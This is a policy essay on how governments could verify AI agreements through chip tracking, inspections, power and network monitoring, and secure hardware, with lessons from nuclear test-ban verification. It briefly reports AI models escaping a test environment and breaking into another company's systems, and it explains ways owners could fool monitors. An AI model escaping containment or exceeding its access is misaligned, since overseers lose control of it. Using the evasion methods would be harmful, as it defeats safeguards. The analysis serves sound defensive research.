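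AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors specialized for AI calculations. A training run creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, and inference is the work of answering requests. Computation is usually measured in arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which limit the computation in a single training run, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, 1,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in a month and the highest in about 80 years.

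*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Verifiers must confirm that the work a data centre's owner declares matches the owner's description and follows the rules. They must also confirm that no large undeclared work is going on, in known data centres or at hidden sites.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

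Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to particular sites, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

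A registry also needs a way to detect chips that have moved. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the answer came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

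Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. The method has several weaknesses:

- It cannot locate chips that are in transit or in a warehouse.
- If the check allows for ordinary network delays, an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is.
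- Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can answer from somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences as well, which the maker would record before selling it.

Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

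A hidden site too small for satellites to recognize could therefore exceed the strictest proposed ceiling in about a month. This is a good reason to focus on tracking chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

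### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors would count the chips at a site, compare their serial numbers with the registry and install cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart believe these inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access.

Chip owners can deceive inspectors who visit a site. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included filling a site with non-working replica servers that had copied labels and serial numbers, and having one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against replicas by switching on a random selection of chips and making each prove its identity with its secret key.

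Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could use AI to fake the footage. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They could also pick some chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy. With any of these methods, inspectors can establish where chips are but learn almost nothing about what the chips are computing.

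### Measuring power

Training repeats a cycle of calculations and updates, so its power use follows a different pattern from that of inference. A sensor clamped around the supply cable can record this pattern without relying on the owner's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on one Nvidia H200 chip. A program using five-second recordings distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved detector, given no examples of the disguise being tested, still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

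*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The monitor learns the pattern of the supply current during permitted work and raises an alarm when the current departs from it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

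This is an impressive result for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, and combining readings from many chips might help. Still, the method would have to produce far fewer false alarms before inspectors could follow up its alerts.

The owner could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording that the monitor used to set its alarm level. The monitor then raised no alarm when a training run shared the chip with inference. Inspectors would have to control what runs on the chip during the recording, which is much harder than attaching a sensor.

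### Limiting and recording network traffic

Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer requests independently. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the difference on four chips in two connected machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes a second and generating images sent up to 700. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore slow training enormously but still allow inference.

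Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to get round the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines exchange results only occasionally. It reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The bursts were still at least 150 times the limit, so a monitor could easily spot them. Under a strict cap, though, 100 gigabytes would get through in just over a day, while 10 terabytes would take almost four months. Larger models have more data to exchange, but better methods of this kind could make the cap much less useful.

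An engineering team could install the software in a couple of person-weeks. However, the prototype runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify the readings. Some kinds of training also consist mostly of inference, so they might stay under the limit.

A network tap provides more information, because it copies the traffic itself. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, sets out a design that would keep the contents private:

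1. A tap on the link between a group of chips and the outside world computes a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the data but changes if anyone alters them.
2. The verifier receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room inside the data centre.
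4. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared work and report whether the results agree.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap in which each side checks the other's hashes, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Stock exchanges and security agencies already use network taps, but nobody has yet built a complete version of this design and tested it against attacks. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

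### How many samples are enough?

Repeating all of a data centre's work would require another data centre of similar size. A random sample is much cheaper. If a share *p* of the recorded work is not what the owner declared, and the verifier repeats *n* random pieces, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose that 1% of the work is falsely declared. Each check then has a 99% chance of picking an honest piece. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of catching the owner. Cankaya gives results for several sample sizes:

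| Pieces of work repeated | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A sample of 300 checks works as well for a billion requests as for a million, so it does not need to grow with the data centre. But 1% of a larger data centre is more computing power. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 1% is 2,000 chips, enough to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks.

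Daily checks largely solve this problem. If the verifier repeats 300 pieces a day, an owner who misuses 0.1% of the fleet has a 26% chance of being caught on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations with 200 chips would take almost five months. Working more slowly would not help the owner, because the hidden run would take up a smaller share of each day's work but face more days of checks. The verifier would expect to pick a piece of the run about 43 times, however fast it went, if each piece represents the same amount of computing.

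The calculation assumes that the hidden work is in the records. A verifier who sampled only from the owner's list would never find work that the owner had left off it. The tap's hashes are a better source, but they miss anything that stays inside the group of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest accounting for all the chips' time. If 5% of the time at a site with 10,000 chips remains unexplained, the owner could use it to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two months.

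The repeated work must also give the same answer. AI chips round their numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. If honest work failed the check once in 1,000 times, running 300 checks a day would create a 26% chance of at least one false accusation each day. An owner caught cheating could also blame rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference can be repeated down to the last bit if the verifier knows certain details. According to Cankaya, these include the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together.

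Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. They let an owner show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. For a fairly small language model, one proof takes about 13 minutes on a single chip, so three chips could produce roughly 300 a day. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as long. Reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof is still unsolved.

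Once a check has confirmed which model ran, comparing it with a list of approved models is simple. It is harder to decide whether a model is safe enough to approve, or whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for testing AI models are still immature, and better hardware would not change that.

### Security hardware

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data private during a calculation and lets the chip prove what code it ran. Two governments could use it to test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues think this could cover an important part of the world's AI chips fairly quickly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced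 state.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a separate security processor to each AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on the idea. The first is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the processor, an enclosure to protect it, and ways to fit both to existing chips. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In some designs, the enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

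The main difficulty is that governments would have to trust the security processor. Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would therefore have each side bring its own computers to the sealed room and release a result only when they agree. The two sides then don't need a processor that both trust, but this method requires very careful control of everything that enters and leaves the room.

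### Asking the people involved

A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. An agreement could protect and reward people who report violations, and let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and closest to being ready, but it is unclear how well they would work.

If 50 people knew about a secret site and each had a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. A government can reduce that chance by involving fewer people, choosing loyal ones and threatening their families. Whistleblowing is therefore likely to work better against a company than against a repressive state.

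### How soon the tools could be ready

| Tool | Progress so far | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Rudimentary version for H100s | About a year to introduce; up to $12.5 million a year to run |
| Inspections | In use for export controls | Immediate, given access |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips | Perhaps several months, the general estimate for devices outside the chip |
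| Traffic limits | Prototype on four chips | A couple of person-weeks for software that the owner could falsify |
| Secure network taps | Design | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration |
| Security hardware | Designs, plus features on some existing chips | Under two years to design and test one add-on version; several years for new chip features |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Little preparation |

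The estimates come from Avellar and Grunewald, Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Baker and colleagues, and the paper on secure taps. Many of the estimates are from researchers who want governments to build these systems, and the shortest times are mostly for first versions. A device that works in a laboratory still has to withstand attacks by a state's best engineers. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.

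Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think that most verification tools need years of research, although wider access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a complete system. Cankaya's target is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The target is based on what Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept, so it is weak evidence of what the system would cost.

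### What governments can already do

The United States tracks some AI chips through its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, can check shipping records and inspect foreign buyers. Data centres approved under one of its programmes must keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year. But BIS has no central chip registry, and Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau's 2027 budget.

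In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Even with these checks, export controls would provide no information about chips inside the United States or those that China makes for itself. Under an agreement between the two countries, China would most want to know about the chips inside the United States, and the United States about those China makes for itself.

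National AI institutes have more experience with models than with chips. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, usually with the developer's consent. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined of how two sides could inspect the code for a private check before using it. This is a small-scale version of what rival governments would need, but these participants were willing to cooperate.

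The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to check a company's declarations, but they don't give it an independent measurement of how much computing the company has done. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

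## What the test-ban record supports for AI, and where it fails

Governments have no AI agreement for these tools to verify, but many researchers and AI company staff want governments to develop them anyway. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories want slowing down to be an option later, but are not asking any company to do so now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

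*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) made a similar case three years earlier, based partly on the test-ban network. It recommended developing private, secure and affordable ways to check AI chips, and setting up a limited verification system that governments could quickly expand once they wanted more. Harack and colleagues argue that early research can make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a consortium of government and industry to pay for prototypes, prizes and a pilot data centre.

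### Four claims, tested

The case for building early depends on four claims: the tools take years to build, political openings are brief, working tools weaken the objection that nobody could detect cheating, and a verification body tends to survive once it is running.

Seismologists spent two decades on trials of test-ban monitoring, and the Secretariat then took from 1997 to 2015 to certify about 85% of the monitoring system. But negotiators agreed on the three non-seismic networks without any such trials, so governments can write an agreement before the equipment is ready. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspections could replace some missing tools, but the Institute for Progress expects that a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. Better tools would therefore mainly make an agreement less intrusive, which could decide whether governments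 accept it.

Openings for a test ban were rare. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists this disagreement among those that prevented a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Multilateral negotiations on a complete ban began only in 1994. They produced a text in under three years, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

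Several openings for AI appeared in 2026:

- In May Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI with the United States, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no parallel statement.
- In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace their progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
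- In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Anthropic's chief executive welcomed (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).
- In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

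None of these steps came with a published way of checking compliance. It is too early to know how long the interest will last, and the test ban offers too few cases to establish a rule.

Nuclear inspections in Iraq provide better evidence that it helps to be ready when an opportunity comes. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting. Governments quickly agreed to stronger inspections. Baker points out that the IAEA could start some of these measures, such as environmental sampling, at once because its existing agreements already allowed them. A new agency would have had to negotiate everything first.

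There is less support for the claim that working tools weaken objections to an agreement. George Shultz changed his mind about the treaty as the network improved, but the Senate never voted on it again. When 274 of the 337 facilities had been certified, Spring and Dodge still called the network insufficient because it could not detect the smallest explosions (*International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, 2013). Daley, drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, argues that how much risk of cheating a government will accept is a political decision. Opponents of an agreement can always ask for more certainty, so better tools will mostly persuade people who wanted an agreement they could check.

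The Milsource's *The CTBT is in danger* (2019) records that the Preparatory Commission has survived well, even though Presidents George W. Bush and Donald Trump both declined to seek ratification. Spring and Dodge recall that the treaty's supporters had wrongly warned that nobody would build the network without ratification.

But the Commission had legal standing, compulsory dues and a very broad membership before it built anything. Plans without such an organization have done much worse. Nobody built the 1958 network of control posts, although Console reports that it could apparently have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4. An AI research programme that depends on grants resembles the 1958 plan more than the Commission.

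### The closest match is the period before 1996

The Secretariat built its stations before the treaty entered into force, but after governments had agreed on a text that named four technologies and 337 facilities. Governments have not negotiated such a text for AI, though Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. AI is therefore closest to the period before the test-ban text was agreed, when experts were still finding out what worked.

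| Stage | Test ban | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National research | Large US seismology programme in the 1960s | Small grants, start-ups and research groups |
| Standing group of government experts | From 1976 | None between rivals; US–China talks are just beginning |
| Joint trials | 1984, 1991 and 1995–2000 | None between rivals |
| Text naming technologies and sites | 1996 | None |
| Organization to build the system | From November 1996 | None |

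Even research on AI verification is small in scale. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for security processors on AI chips, and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, the United States had spent about $450 million on seismology by 1970, before adjusting for inflation. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls that count optimistic.

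If governments fitted sensors to every large data centre now, they would have to guess what a future agreement will forbid. A sensor that distinguishes training from inference would help enforce a limit on training, but not a rule about how people may use a model. The test-ban experience therefore supports funding trials now more than mass installation. A chip registry is a reasonable exception, because almost any agreement on computing would need one.

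### What a joint AI trial would involve

An AI group could have as narrow and technical a task as the Group of Scientific Experts had, but it would need people from private companies as well as governments. Daley suggests including AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, hardware security experts and independent scientists. The work could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises.

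Some American and Chinese researchers already write together about verifying frontier AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries start smaller, by sharing methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. That would not test any monitoring equipment, but it would get the experts working together.

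Small pilots are also under way, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two. Amodo is building a system that records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the chips' work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded "red team" tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that engineers can make fairly realistic demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts. A joint trial would let a rival government's engineers attack such systems too.

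**Test cases.** Earthquakes happen every day, so seismologists had a steady supply of events to practice on. Nobody can count on a similar supply of known, hidden training runs, so an AI trial would have to stage them. The Institute for Progress suggests giving each team a cluster that draws less than a megawatt and having the teams sign mock agreements. Prizes would go to teams that cheat without being caught, or that prove another team cheated. All the teams could face the same set of problems, such as training disguised as inference, one run split between several sites, chips missing from the registry, and a deliberate shutdown presented as a fault.

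The AI equivalent of the seismic trials' data centres would be a sealed computer room, shared by both sides, for rerunning samples of declared computing work. Harack and colleagues call this a mutually verified data centre. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate by RAND, a research organization, that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million. That facility would have a different purpose, but the figure suggests that governments could easily afford a pilot joint centre.

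Rivals would probably not trust a single centre at first. They could begin as the seismologists did in 1991, with each side analysing the same cases on its own machines and comparing the results. They could merge the centres later. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to lead the early work. It accepts that this might reduce foreign trust because it thinks speed matters more. That is reasonable for prototypes, but other countries had helped to design the Arlington system for years before the United States paid for it. China may insist on redesigning tools it did not help design.

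**Success criteria.** The participants should agree in advance on what counts as success, including how many hidden runs a monitor must catch, how fast, and with how many false alarms. A few good results would prove little, because a monitor that caught all 30 staged runs could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90%. To show a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, it would have to catch 299 in a row. To show with the same confidence that false alarms happen less than once a month, it would have to run for three months without one.

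Speed matters because, as Daley notes, detection after someone has trained and copied a model still provides information but comes too late to be a warning. The trial should also measure leakage by having the other side's experts try to work out secrets, such as a model's size or release date, from the monitor's reports. Daley would publish the conclusions but keep the successful ways of cheating secret.

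### Where building would be different

A seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China, but most AI monitoring has to happen inside the data centre, because no sensor that far away can detect what the centre is computing. Seismic stations elsewhere can often make up for a missing one, but if a government refused to let monitors into its data centres, other countries could rely only on satellites, spies and chip sales records.

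The buildings are also mostly private. The Secretariat deals with governments and pays local institutions to run stations, whereas an AI agreement would depend on companies that have customers and competitors. Governments would have to require those companies by law to cooperate. The same chips may serve commercial products, research and intelligence work, and Daley warns that even records of how many chips are available and when they fail could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power. The test-ban network sends its raw data to every signatory, but an AI monitoring system could not do that and would have to report only whether the owner followed the rules.

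Needing fewer hosts at first is a partial advantage for AI monitoring. The test-ban network needs the cooperation of 89 states, while an agreement on the most advanced AI could start with the United States, China and a fairly small number of companies. Developers in both countries also use many chips abroad, so the countries hosting those chips would have to join eventually. But with so few hosts, a refusal by either the United States or China would end the arrangement.

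Another difficulty is that AI keeps changing, whereas a kiloton means the same as it did in 1996. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. This argument is strong for rules on what models can do but weaker for limits on computing, since inspectors can count chips and measure power.

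Yet a fixed limit on computing becomes less effective over time. The Institute for Progress estimates that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could, after two years, train a model that would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> operations at the start. Models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to detect.

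### Station time and AI time

The Secretariat certified 36 facilities in 2003, probably its best year. Even at that rate, certifying all 337 would have taken more than nine years. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling about every seven months, according to the Institute for Progress. If that trend continued, the length would grow more than threefold in the 12 months it took to build the infrasound station at Freyung, and more than a hundredfold in the four years it took to rebuild Chile's hydrophone station.

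AI monitors should be faster to install than the test-ban network because they don't require work like laying a cable in the Southern Ocean. Daley recommends short trials that the participants can revise, rather than trials seven years apart, as the first two seismic ones were. But getting permission seems to have delayed the test-ban network more than engineering did, so lawyers and diplomats could usefully start now on model access agreements, customs rules for monitoring equipment and procedures for protecting secrets.

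### Three objections

Critics can object that early construction would lock in the wrong tools, and nuclear inspections are a serious example. The IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on sites that governments declared, and inspectors missed secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. According to Baker, the negotiators had reportedly assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any hidden sites. A stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, was the remedy, but each state had to consent to it separately, and some still have not. The Institute for Progress also expects intelligence agencies to play a large part in finding undeclared data centres, so an AI agreement could repeat the mistake.

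Baker's reply is to start with an incomplete system and give its staff powers that they can extend. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, began by inspecting research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities. The reply is convincing for powers but less so for equipment, which can be slow to change. Even a software change at the Vienna data centre took about 16 years, from a workshop in 2009 to approval in 2025.

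Another worry is that monitoring will leak secrets or be used for spying. Baker responds with two precedents. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design, and the IAEA says nobody has ever substantiated a leak of its confidential inspection data. The claim about leaks is the agency's own, but governments still let its inspectors in.

The precedents are less reassuring for AI, because a rival can store monitoring data and analyse it years later with better software. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the other side becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, and the fear grows. Methods for revealing only the answer to an agreed question have worked in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile state. Cankaya adds that the monitoring equipment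 must not give hackers a new way in. These are good reasons to hold trials early, on small clusters without valuable secrets.

The last objection is that states may settle for an early monitoring system instead of committing to a treaty. Spring and Dodge noted with approval that the United States benefits from the test-ban network without ratifying the treaty. This is less likely with AI, because a government gets no data from inside a rival's data centres until the rival agrees to provide it.

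Voluntary domestic measures are a more plausible substitute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this access is the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and that governments should require it of other companies. The evaluators' work could provide useful experience, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and politicians may cite the arrangement as a reason not to pass a law.

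### Design choices

An agreement should separate its goals from its tools. The test-ban treaty names its stations, and the list is hard to change before entry into force. A better model is the radionuclide experts' planning target of a 90% chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days. An AI agreement could set a similar target for detecting undeclared training runs and, from the day of signature, let a technical body change the tools and review the computing limit every year. Since some nuclear negotiators feared that governments would use flexibility to weaken inspections, the technical body should not be able to lower the target. There is good evidence that fixed lists and narrow powers cause trouble, but this proposal also assumes that an AI body would use its freedom well.

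Governments should also provide for replacement from the start. Replacing $1 billion of monitoring equipment costs an average of $50 million a year if it lasts 20 years, and $250 million a year if it lasts four. The four-year life is a guess based on how quickly AI chips become outdated. The Secretariat's backlog is strong evidence that governments put off this spending when it competes with everything else in an annual budget. A levy on each registered chip, paid into a separate fund, would grow with the workload and would not depend on one large government paying its dues. The test-ban system has nothing like this levy, so its record can't show whether one would work.

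The duty to send data should begin before the agreement enters into force. Some Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, which showed that a legal duty is not enough, but two of them kept recording. AI monitors should also store signed records in a sealed unit on site, so that cutting the connection delays the evidence without destroying it. The rules should set a deadline for restoring the connection, after which inspectors may visit. Governments could write the duty into national licences for large data centres, which would bind the owners before the treaty is ratified. The need for backup records is based on evidence from the stations, while the use of licences is an analogy with other regulated industries.

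The rule for entry into force is the hardest to design. The test-ban treaty gives each of 44 named states a veto, and it has still not entered into force. An AI agreement could instead require ratification by states that together host a certain share of the world's AI chips. But if the threshold is 80%, any state with more than 20% can still block the agreement, and an agreement without the United States or China might achieve little anyway.

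A staged rule would do better. Each state could be required to register chips and accept monitors as soon as it ratifies, while the limits on AI development would wait until enough of the main hosts had joined. A government that refused to join could delay the limits, but it could not stop the others from building and using the monitoring system. Austria's similar proposal for the test ban failed in 1996. Thirty years of evidence support the case against single-state vetoes, but nobody knows whether the main AI powers would sign an agreement without them.
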